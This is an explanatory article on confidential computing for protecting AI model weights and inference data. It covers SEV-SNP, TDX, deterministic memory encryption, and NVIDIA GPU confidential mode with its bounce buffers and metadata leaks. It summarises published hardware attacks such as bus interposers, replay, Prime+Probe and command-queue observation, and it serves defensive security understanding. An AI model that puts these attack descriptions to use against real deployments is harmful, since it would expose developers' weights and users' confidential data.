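# The limits of confidential computing for protecting AI model weights and inference data

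## What is confidential computing meant to do for AI?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent a machine's operator from reading the memory of a program running on it. AI developers use it to protect a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and are effectively the model itself, and the prompts and answers that users exchange with the model. Both are often stored or processed on machines that belong to someone else.

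### Why disk and network encryption fall short

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (in a processor and its working memory while a program calculates with it). Disk encryption has long protected data at rest, as TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, has for data in transit. Neither protects data while a program is using it.

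A language model answers a prompt by turning it into numbers and multiplying them by its weights, layer after layer. This multiplication uses unencrypted values and produces an unencrypted answer, so the computation requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. Homomorphic encryption would remove this requirement by calculating on data without decrypting it, but according to the paper, it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that inference requires.

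Model weights are harder to protect than other valuable secrets. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) compares them with the master keys of certificate authorities and with cryptocurrency "cold wallets", which their owners can keep disconnected from the internet. A key that must stay online can be kept inside a small security chip that performs only a few operations. Weights are useful only on large machines that answer requests all day, so the decrypted file has to be on those machines.

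### The developer, the user and the operator

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 140 GB. The developer rents a server with eight GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic in AI) from a cloud company and spreads the weights evenly across them, about 17.5 GB on each. It then sells access to the model. One customer is a law firm that pastes draft contracts into the model.

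The developer, as model owner, wants the weights and the model's architecture hidden from the cloud company and the law firm. The law firm, as user, wants its contracts and the model's answers hidden from the cloud company and preferably from the developer too. The cloud company, as operator, has little of its own to hide, but it wants to be able to show both customers that it could not have seen what they want hidden. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, announced controls in October 2026 that it described as "designed to keep CoreWeave out of the customer's trust chain", although its protection for data in use on NVIDIA's newest hardware was still only planned then.

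Keeping a user's prompt from the developer is harder than keeping it from the operator, because the developer usually supplies the program that reads the prompt in protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore also require that the user can verify which program is running and audit what it does with the data. Without these checks, a service may still keep the data from the operator, but its users have to trust what the developer says about the program.

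The user and the operator can also be the same party, as when a bank insists on running the model on its own servers. The developer's main concern is then its own customer. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes growing pressure on developers as customers, some of them restricted to clouds within one country, ask for valuable models on infrastructure they control, where only a contract protects the weights. The standard, from the company OPAQUE, keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions.

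AI companies were asking for such protection before the hardware was ready. In May 2024 OpenAI called for "trusted computing" on AI accelerators. It hoped for GPUs that could be verified as genuine and unaltered, weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU, and weights and user data encrypted so that only particular GPUs could decrypt them. It also called the technology nascent and its success "far from given". A year later Anthropic published its paper with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. The accompanying post, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), gives weight security and user privacy as the reasons for the work and describes it as an early sketch. The paper links weight security to the two highest of the five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, has defined for model weights.

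Demand from business customers is more recent. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, links this demand to public disputes over what OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had seen and retained from customers. Kerner also reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, now offers a service that the company says even it cannot look into. According to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems in production. The post also gives a personal estimate of about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch one by mid-2027.

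### Isolation and proof

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates to keep the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from reading or altering the memory inside. A TEE can be as small as a single process, but AI services mostly use confidential virtual machines (CVMs), which are whole virtual machines, with their own operating systems, that run as TEEs. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are the processor features that create CVMs, mainly by encrypting their memory and controlling access to it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a matching mode since the Hopper generation.

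The host is everything on the machine outside the TEE: the firmware, the ordinary operating system, the hypervisor (the software that creates and schedules virtual machines) and the operator who controls them. On a conventional server, the host has full control of the machine. Cohere's *Security Model* notes that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory.

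The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" here means only that the user must rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. In the running example, the trusted computing base includes the server's main processor, the eight GPUs, the firmware of both, the operating system inside the CVM and the inference program. Confidential computing removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's administrators from the trusted computing base.

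Isolation alone doesn't let the developer verify remotely that a rented server is isolated, so confidential computing also provides attestation. As the CVM starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into it. Changing one byte of that code changes the hash. The hardware then issues an attestation report containing these measurements, signed with a key that can be traced to the chip maker (Intel calls the report a quote). The developer runs a key service that holds the decryption key for the weights and releases it only to a TEE whose report it accepts. The user's software can also check the environment before sending a prompt. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation, because the same environment has to satisfy both the model provider and the user.

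The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines the term as protecting data while a program works on it, by running the calculation inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. The definition requires attestation but not encryption, which the paper describes only as the most common technique. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that a company which moves its work into CVMs but never checks their attestation reports is not yet doing confidential computing, because nothing would stop its data from flowing to a misconfigured or downgraded server.

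### What the protection leaves out

Designers of these systems assume a strong attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the attacker complete control of every machine, network and storage bucket outside the TEE, and each of the three parties treats the other two as potential attackers. The Consortium's 2022 analysis states a more modest aim for the technology, which is to reduce the operator's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable", and adds that there is no absolute security. It also acknowledges that some attackers, including nation states and certain academic institutions, may weigh the costs differently.

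That concession is a large one for model weights. An attack may cost far more than one law firm's contracts are worth and still cost little compared with the value of a frontier model, and OpenAI says that sophisticated actors with strategic aims are after its weights. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a practitioner's essay from 2026, argues that the technology's weaknesses matter most against a well-resourced attacker with privileged access to the infrastructure, which is the attacker it is meant to stop. Its author still uses confidential computing extensively, because the attack it blocks, reading memory through a compromised hypervisor, is much easier than any that remain.

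The usual threat model covers attacks by the host's software, attacks on the attestation protocol and the cryptography, and some simple physical attacks. It excludes availability, because the cloud company can switch the server off, cut its network or refuse to start the CVM. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* therefore relies on the operator for availability. It also relies on the operator to launch the CVM correctly and run the platform as approved.

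Confidential computing also does not protect against faults in the protected program. The hardware keeps outsiders from reading the CVM's memory but does not control what the software inside does with it. An inference server that has a security hole or logs every prompt still passes attestation if the key service has approved that version. NVIDIA lists both cases among the threats its design does not defend against, along with a malicious system image from the model provider and a compromised administrator of the key service.

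Side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from traces such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it draws, are not clearly inside or outside the scope of confidential computing. The Consortium's 2022 analysis says that confidentiality depends on the assumption that no exploitable side channel exists, and it makes chip makers and application developers jointly responsible for closing side channels. NVIDIA lists them as an exclusion.

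The documents do not fully agree on physical attacks. The 2022 analysis excludes attacks during a chip's manufacture and sophisticated attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. It counts monitoring memory buses and extracting memory modules as basic attacks, which confidential computing should withstand. NVIDIA excludes all physical attacks. The Consortium's 2026 paper says that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends in part on the physical security of the data centre. A buyer who had read only the 2022 analysis would expect more protection than suppliers now offer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a vendor's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which none of these threat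 models supports.

ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. The agency advises users to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development, and to include the residual risks in their threat model.

### One prompt, from the law firm and back

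Before the service can answer anything, the weights have to arrive. The developer encrypts the 140 GB file and uploads it to the cloud company's storage, where the operator can copy it but not open it. The server fetches the file, the CVM presents its attestation report, and the key service sends the key. The CVM decrypts the weights in its own memory and passes them to the GPUs, where they stay for as long as the service runs. A contract from the law firm then takes a longer route:

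1. The prompt starts in plaintext on a lawyer's computer, which encrypts it and sends it across the internet.
2. It reaches a front-end server that checks the account and routes the request. In many designs the encrypted connection ends here, and the contract lies open in the memory of a machine outside the CVM. To avoid this, the user's software can encrypt the prompt with a key that only the attested CVM can use.
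3. Inside the CVM, the inference program decrypts the prompt (if the front end has not already done so), splits it into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, and queues it beside other customers' requests.
4. The CVM encrypts the tokens again and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of unprotected memory through which data passes between a CVM and a GPU. The GPU copies them across the server's internal connection and decrypts them.
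5. In the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, the tokens meet the weights. The calculation leaves intermediate values there too, including a cache of the conversation so far. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* gives this as the reason why protecting the main processor alone is not enough.
6. Because the model is spread over eight GPUs, they exchange intermediate values throughout the calculation, over direct links between the cards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design.
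7. The answer goes back token by token through a bounce buffer to the CVM, which turns it into text, encrypts it and returns it by way of the front end.
8. Copies may outlive the request in logs, in caches that speed up repeated prompts, in document stores that the model searches, and in the records of systems that watch for abuse.

Anthropic's sketch is similar. User data must be in plaintext on both the API server, which receives requests, and the inference server, which runs the model. Weights go only to the inference server. The post describes a design for the inference server and treats the API server as equally important but out of scope. Even for the inference server, Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep relying on its compute providers for the data centre's physical security and for the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not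 yet well established.

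## How do SEV-SNP and TDX protect a virtual machine?

While the law firm's contract is inside the CVM, it is stored in ordinary memory modules (DRAM) on the server's motherboard, alongside memory used by the hypervisor and other customers. The developer's weights pass through the same modules on their way to the GPUs. SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt the CVM's private data when the processor writes it to these modules. With encryption alone, a malicious hypervisor could still overwrite data it cannot read, swap one page of memory for another or restore an old copy. Both designs therefore also control which software may use each piece of memory.

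### A write to memory and a read back

Suppose the inference program has split the contract into tokens and now stores one of them. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out the path for AMD's processors, and Intel (2026), in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, describes a similar one for its own:

1. The token starts in plaintext in one of the processor's registers. It moves to the cache, the small fast memory on the chip, still in plaintext.
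2. The processor works out where in DRAM the token belongs, which takes two translations. The CVM's own page tables turn the program's address into a guest physical address, a location in memory as the CVM sees it. Another set of tables turns that into a system physical address, the real location.
3. The processor labels the access with a number that identifies the CVM's key. AMD calls the number an ASID and Intel calls it a KeyID.
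4. Sooner or later the cache needs the space and pushes out the 64-byte line that contains the token. The memory controller, which is also on the chip, picks the key that matches the label, encrypts the line and sends the ciphertext to DRAM.
5. When the program wants the token again, the controller fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and puts the plaintext back in the cache. If the line never left the cache, no encryption took place.

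The processor encrypts data as it leaves the chip. Data in the cache is unencrypted and protected only by a label that identifies its virtual machine. *SEV-Step* (2023) describes how AMD's processors use the ASID as this label to keep virtual machines' data apart. The processor also saves register contents to memory whenever the hypervisor takes over from the confidential virtual machine, so these need protection too. AMD's original SEV saved them in plaintext. Its successor, SEV-ES, introduced in 2017, encrypts them, and SEV-SNP inherited this encryption.

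### AMD's security processor and the Reverse Map Table

AMD's server chips contain a second, much smaller processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. When the hypervisor creates a CVM, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it and loads the key into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use. According to Asad and colleagues, a chip typically has a few hundred ASIDs, which limits how many CVMs can be active at once.

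The hypervisor still has to allocate the machine's memory, so it controls the tables for the second translation. The first two versions of SEV did not restrict how it used them. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) describes those versions as assuming a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one with bugs but no bad intent. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor, and its basic rule is that when a CVM reads a private page, it must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

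The Reverse Map Table (RMP) enforces most of this rule. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory, so a server with 1 TB of memory needs about 4 GB for the table. Each entry records which CVM owns the page, the page's guest physical address and whether the CVM has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever a CVM uses its private memory and whenever any software writes to memory, and it applies the same check to devices that access memory directly. If the hypervisor tries to write to a CVM's private page, the processor blocks the write and raises a fault, so the hypervisor can't replace the page's contents with junk or an old copy. The hypervisor's reads skip the check because AMD relies on encryption to make them harmless.

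Remapping is harder to stop because the hypervisor doesn't have to write to the CVM's page. Suppose the CVM has stored a contract at its address A, which maps to physical page X. The hypervisor prepares another page, Y, assigns it to the same CVM at the same address and changes its tables so that A maps to Y. Assigning a page always clears the "accepted" mark in the page's RMP entry, and only the CVM can set it. When the CVM next reads A, the processor raises an exception because Y lacks the mark. The CVM has already accepted a page at A, so it can treat the exception as an attack and shut down.

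This defence depends on the operating system inside the CVM. If its kernel responded to the exception by accepting A again, the hypervisor could then switch between X and Y repeatedly without detection. AMD's simplest remedy is a kernel that accepts all its memory at boot and refuses to accept any more. The RMP is also vulnerable during initialisation. It is stored in DRAM and protected by its own entries, so the security processor has to initialise it before that protection exists. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack on this step.

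### Intel's module and its page tables

Intel does much of this work in software. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs on the main cores in a special processor mode called SEAM. According to Intel's TDX white paper, the module has a reserved memory range, and the processor aborts any attempt by other software or a device to access it. The hypervisor still controls how much memory a CVM gets and when it runs, but it must call the module to add or remove a private page.

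TDX uses two sets of tables for the second translation. The hypervisor manages one set, which covers pages that the CVM shares with the outside. The other set, the secure page tables, covers private pages. These tables are in protected memory, and only the module can edit them. The module also tracks the owner of every page so that two CVMs never receive the same one. If the module adds a page while the CVM is running, the CVM must accept the page before using it, much as under SEV-SNP.

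The processor puts the KeyID in the top bits of the physical address. TDX has a range of private KeyIDs, and software outside SEAM cannot use an address that contains one. Each 64-byte line of memory also has an ownership bit. A write with a private KeyID sets the bit to 1, and a full-line write with any other KeyID clears it. If the hypervisor reads a line whose bit is 1, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If it overwrites the whole line, the write succeeds but clears the bit, and the CVM's next read returns the fixed pattern with an error signal that Intel calls poison.

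Intel's logical integrity mode relies on the ownership bit. Some processors also offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which stores a short authentication tag with each line. Intel's documents give the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. At 28 bits, a random change to the line would escape detection about once in 268 million attempts. The tag occupies bits that server memory provides for error correction, so it adds no memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors. The tag improves protection against Rowhammer, an attack in which software flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

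Against a hypervisor that works only through software, the two designs aim for nearly the same result by different means:

| The hypervisor tries to | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Read a private page | It gets ciphertext, or nothing useful if ciphertext hiding is on | It gets a fixed pattern |
| Overwrite the page | The RMP check blocks the write | The write succeeds, but the CVM's next read fails |
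| Remap an address to another page | The CVM gets an exception, because it has not accepted the new page | Only the module can edit the secure page tables |
| Replay an old copy | The RMP check blocks the write | It cannot read the ciphertext to copy it, and any write clears the ownership bit |

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Current processors from both companies encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes with AES, the standard cipher, in a mode called XTS or its close relative XEX. For one block, the formula is:

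C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, and E_K1 is the AES cipher under the key K1. ⊕ (xor) combines two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. T is the tweak, a value that depends on the block's address. Intel's processors compute it by encrypting the physical address with a second key. The AMD processors that *Cipherfix* (2022) describes derive it from the block's address and a random seed generated at boot.

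A toy example with four-bit blocks shows the effect. Let T be 1010 at address A and 0011 at address B, and suppose the cipher maps 1100 to 0111, 1011 to 0100, and 0101 to 1001.

| Write | Plaintext P | P ⊕ T | After the cipher | Ciphertext C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First write to A | 0110 | 1100 | 0111 | 1101 |
| Second write to A | 0001 | 1011 | 0100 | 1110 |
| Third write to A | 0110 | 1100 | 0111 | 1101 |
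| Write to B | 0110 | 0101 | 1001 | 1010 |

The same plaintext encrypts to 1101 at A and 1010 at B, so equal data at different addresses does not look equal. Copying A's ciphertext to B would not help an attacker, because decrypting it with B's tweak would give an unrelated value. At one address, however, the same plaintext always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who sees 1101, 1110 and 1101 at A learns that the first and third values were the same, without knowing the key. Encryption alone also does not prevent replay. If an attacker puts 1101 back at A after the second write, the processor decrypts it to 0110, which is a valid old value.

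This memory encryption is deterministic, and Intel warns that an observer can build a separate dictionary of ciphertexts for each of the four blocks in a 64-byte line. The dictionary is most useful when a block has few possible values. Weights are less exposed than keys because a program loads them once and doesn't change them, while a signing routine may repeatedly use pieces of a secret key at the same addresses. *Cipherfix* describes earlier work that extracted cryptographic keys from CVMs in this way. A program can defend itself by mixing random bits into a block, but this requires extra storage, and the bits must be fresh on every write because adding them only once just makes the dictionary larger.

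The encryption is deterministic in every processor generation, but the key length varies. AMD's third-generation EPYC chips (Milan), the first with SEV-SNP, use XEX with 128-bit keys. The fourth generation (Genoa) and its successors support XTS with 256-bit keys, though the platform may still use the older mode unless the CVM's launch policy forbids it. TDX arrived with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors, as Cheng and colleagues note. Intel's *Memory Encryption Technologies Specification* (2026) lists the mode as XTS with 128-bit or 256-bit keys, depending on the processor.

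The tweaks in AMD's earliest versions were too easy to guess. *SEVurity* (2020) found that each tweak constant had only 32 bits of randomness, which let a malicious hypervisor work out the entire set. Later versions use stronger, randomised tweaks, according to *undeSErVed trust* (2021).

### What Intel gave up for larger memories

Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates part of a single program in an area called an enclave. On desktop and laptop chips, SGX could detect replay even by someone tampering with the memory modules. It kept a counter for each protected line of memory and increased it at every write. The counters formed a tree in which each level protected the one below, and the top level stayed on the chip. If an attacker restored an old line and its old counter, they would no longer match the level above, and the attacker could not change the top level.

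This tree does not scale well. Each added level covers eight times as much memory, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) gives the increase from client to server hardware as 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048, which would require four more levels with the same on-chip storage. The tree also takes up memory, and checking a line means fetching counters from several levels, which uses memory bandwidth. Caching recovers some of the loss, but Intel's engineers removed the tree, leaving only a small encryption delay on each memory access.

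Intel's engineers then had to replace the protection against malicious software that the integrity tree had also provided. Without it, such software could map two addresses to the same memory and get around SGX's access checks. The engineers added an ownership bit to the error-correction data to catch access from outside the protected region. They found no hardware check that could catch two addresses inside the region while the machine was running, so trusted firmware looks for these duplicates at boot.

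Johnson and colleagues' comparison of the old and new SGX lists integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks for the old version but not the new one. They also limit the new version's confidentiality to attackers who see the ciphertext only once. Intel's 2026 paper assesses TDX similarly. It credits both integrity modes with partial confidentiality against physical attacks, but only the cryptographic mode with partial integrity, and neither with replay protection. The authentication tag cannot prevent replay because it covers only the ciphertext, the tweak and some status bits. None of these shows how recent the data is, so an old memory line with its old tag passes the check.

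AMD's designs have no such tree. The RMP records who owns a page but not what the page contains, so it cannot reveal a change made in the memory module. AMD says SEV-SNP can withstand an attacker who removes the modules and analyses them offline, but its threat model excludes attacks on the memory bus while the CVM is running. In return, the slowdown is small. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports about 4% on a general processor benchmark and 2% on Java server tests for third-generation EPYC chips.

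Some researchers doubt that a processor must choose between scale and replay protection. In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) propose a processor that uses data before verification finishes and replaces the tree of counters with a forest of authentication codes. They report that it is 10% faster than the nearest competing design. *SecScale* would not help servers already in use, because microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption engine in current processors, according to Intel (as reported by Chuang and colleagues).

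### AMD's ciphertext hiding

Under the original SEV-SNP, the hypervisor could watch a CVM's ciphertext change, because the RMP does not check the hypervisor's reads. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC chips (Zen 5) support ciphertext hiding, which stops the memory controller from giving a CVM's ciphertext to software that does not own the page. The platform has to enable this feature, but a CVM can be configured not to start without it, and the attestation report shows whether it is active. The fixed pattern that TDX returns serves the same purpose.

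The encryption remains deterministic. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor, and anyone else who has to go through the processor, from reading the ciphertext, but the same ciphertext still travels along the bus to the memory modules. Someone can record it by placing an interposer, a small circuit, between a module and its slot. Chuang and colleagues did this on a Zen 5 system with ciphertext hiding. For the law firm, the feature is therefore a good defence against a cloud administrator working through software, but it does not stop a technician with the right equipment and physical access to the server.

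### What stays outside the protection

Devices such as network cards and disks normally cannot use private memory. Their data passes through shared pages, like the GPU's bounce buffer, so software in the CVM has to encrypt it first. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) gives TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for storage as the usual methods. Newer AMD chips support Trusted I/O, which lets a compatible device use private memory directly once the CVM has verified the device's identity.

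The hypervisor can also gain information by tracking which pages a CVM uses. It can make a page temporarily unavailable and wait for the fault that occurs when the CVM tries to access it. AMD excludes this from SEV-SNP's protection, and in 2020 it argued that such patterns mainly reveal which program is running, whereas the most sensitive information is usually the data. That argument holds for a program whose memory use doesn't depend on its input, but it is weaker for a tokenizer, which looks up pieces of text in a table and may access different entries for different prompts.

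An attacker can get a finer view by measuring timing. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the shared cache with its own data, lets the CVM run and then measures which entries have become slow to read because the CVM's activity pushed them out. Intel acknowledges that a mechanism it added to protect TDX memory can make this observation more precise, down to a single cache line. The standard defence is to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Cryptographic libraries often follow this rule, but applying it to an inference server's whole software stack is much harder.

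The software inside the CVM also can't assume that information from the hypervisor is correct. AMD gives the example of a malicious hypervisor that understates the size of the area needed to save processor state. The guest then reserves too little memory, and the processor writes past the end of it. SEV-SNP has optional features that check such information and restrict the interrupts a hypervisor can send.

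Some of the code inside the CVM may come from the cloud company. Microsoft's Azure runs a paravisor, a layer between the customer's operating system and the hypervisor, so that customers can move existing systems into CVMs with little change. The paravisor uses SEV-SNP's internal privilege levels, the highest of which has full access to the CVM's memory. If a customer chooses to use it, the trusted computing base includes Microsoft's paravisor, although it no longer includes Microsoft's hypervisor.

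## Is the accelerator's memory encrypted?

On NVIDIA's H100, the weights are encrypted on their way to the GPU but stored as plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where only access controls keep the host from reading them. NVIDIA's technical documents do not clearly indicate that the newer B200 and B300 differ. Protecting the weights on the GPU therefore depends on how they reach it, how access to them is controlled there, and what happens when the session ends.

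### The route through the bounce buffer

The developer's 140 GB of weights start in the CVM's private memory, which the GPU and other devices cannot read. The PCIe connection between the CVM and the GPU also crosses a motherboard that the operator controls. The two therefore need shared keys before any weights move.

NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the CVM, opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the key agreement as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends a public number derived from a private one, then combines the number it receives with its own private number. Both arrive at the same secret, which someone who only records the exchange cannot compute.

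Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, found that an H100 and its driver derive 44 session keys from the secret. The eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of them. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction at both the driver and application levels of the software. The other 12 keys cover commands, error reports and memory clearing.

Each GPU's 17.5 GB share then passes through the bounce buffer in encrypted pieces. A copy engine fetches each piece across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports pieces of about 517 KB for transfers out of a B200. At that size, one GPU's share would take about 34,000 pieces.

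The cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, avoids two weaknesses of the processors' memory encryption. It mixes a counter into each message, so equal plaintexts give different ciphertexts, and it adds an authentication tag that reveals any change. The receiver keeps its own count, so a message that an attacker resends fails the check.

This works only if the counter never repeats under the same key. NVIDIA's software can replace keys to prevent a repeat, but in its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed this feature as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that Hopper mode, transfers fail once the counter runs out, and the customer has to restart the CVM to get new keys.

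Encrypted loading is slow because the software uses only about one processor core per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large transfers to a B200, fast enough for eight GPUs loading in parallel to receive their shares of the weights in just under two seconds. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s with confidential mode on and 51.6 GB/s with it off, so loading would take about 5 seconds instead of a third of a second. This delay occurs only at start-up, because the weights then stay on the GPU.

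### The GPU's firewall and security processors

Most of the GPU's memory forms a compute protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reaching it over PCIe. Once one of the GPU's compute units has accessed this region, that unit cannot access memory outside the region, so a program on the GPU cannot directly write the weights to unprotected memory. The copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it first.

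The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations a host normally uses to configure the card. Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA keeps some registers open for management and has not published what each one does, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of these are harmless. Confidential mode also disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health readings.

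Several small processors on the GPU run these protections. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which handles the SPDM session and commands from the driver. A third processor, SEC2, verifies signed commands and clears memory. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also switches the GPU into confidential mode, but according to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor does this. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor does it because the firmware is closed, but they consider the question unimportant for security, since the customer has to trust both processors.

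### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested these protections on a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. They used only one of the GPUs because their system did not yet support several in one CVM. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced the encryption library with a copy that recorded its use, and read the unprotected memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and examined six routes between the CVM and the GPU.

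The clearest leak was in the queue that carries commands to the GPU System Processor. The driver encrypts each command but leaves the queue's headers and a table of its memory addresses in plaintext. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can easily find it by scanning memory one page at a time for a value that matches its location. The headers show when commands arrive, and an attacker can identify a command's type with high accuracy if it fills more than one slot in the queue. An attacker could also change the queue's read and write pointers, which might repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers did not extract any weights or user data this way.

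The next three routes leaked less:

- **Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor:** the researchers logged 4,394 transfers over one CVM's lifetime. The contents were encrypted, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing gives away something about size.
- **Memory faults:** the GPU encrypts its error reports, but the host can see when a new one arrives. The researchers rate the risk as low because faults are rare.
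- **Unified memory:** this feature moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. The channel that sets it up has unprotected queue pointers and completion signals, but SEC2 checks a signature on each command, which should stop an attacker from substituting new ones.

Memory clearing, the fifth route, has a similar gap: its commands are signed but readable, and its completion signals are unprotected.

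The sixth route carries the weights, prompts and answers through CUDA, NVIDIA's partly closed-source software for programming GPUs. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested but had to infer how it used them. Asad and Grunseid later copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU to the CVM and recorded 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption function during the copy. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk data in that direction, but it does not show that every small control structure has the same protection.

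In their talk slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". For the law firm, this means the operator can learn something about when and how the GPU is working, but nothing in the study suggests that the operator can read the contract. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper mentions no reply. In the paper, they recommend encrypting the queue metadata as well as the commands.

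### Direct access without a bounce buffer

AMD's Trusted I/O and Intel's TDX Connect remove the bounce buffer by giving a verified GPU direct access to private memory. Both use the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard for extending a TEE to devices such as GPUs. Under a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware encrypts all traffic on the PCIe link. Software then no longer has to decide what to encrypt, a decision that had left the queue metadata in plaintext.

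The processor and the GPU must both support these standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. The CVM also has to trust the GPU more, because a compromised GPU could then read the CVM's private memory.

NVIDIA's white paper describes direct access in one place as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors and software, and in another as a future feature. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. A customer should therefore expect a bounce buffer unless the cloud company can show otherwise.

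### What each generation encrypts

| GPU | Link to the CPU | NVLink between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | HBM, access-controlled only |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | HBM, access-controlled; no documented encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | One GPU per CVM as of August 2025 | External memory, encrypted |
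| Vera Rubin | Inside the protected domain | Inside the protected domain, across a whole rack | HBM, encryption unconfirmed |

NVLink connects NVIDIA GPUs directly to each other. Hopper's eight-GPU mode gives one CVM all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, so no other customer shares the links. Traffic on them is unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. Someone able to tap the links or switches on an H100 server could therefore read values computed from the law firm's contract. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but this protection also had to wait for software. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release still allowed only one B200 per CVM. A 2026 NVIDIA post on performance lists support for up to eight.

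Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A paper from September 2025 states that they do, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe the weights as encrypted "in GPU memory". *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that HBM holds plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell. Neither of the 2026 papers tested this. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, and their list of what confidential mode encrypts does not include HBM. *CloakLM* relies on the IBM and Ohio State study, which ran experiments only on the H100, a Hopper GPU.

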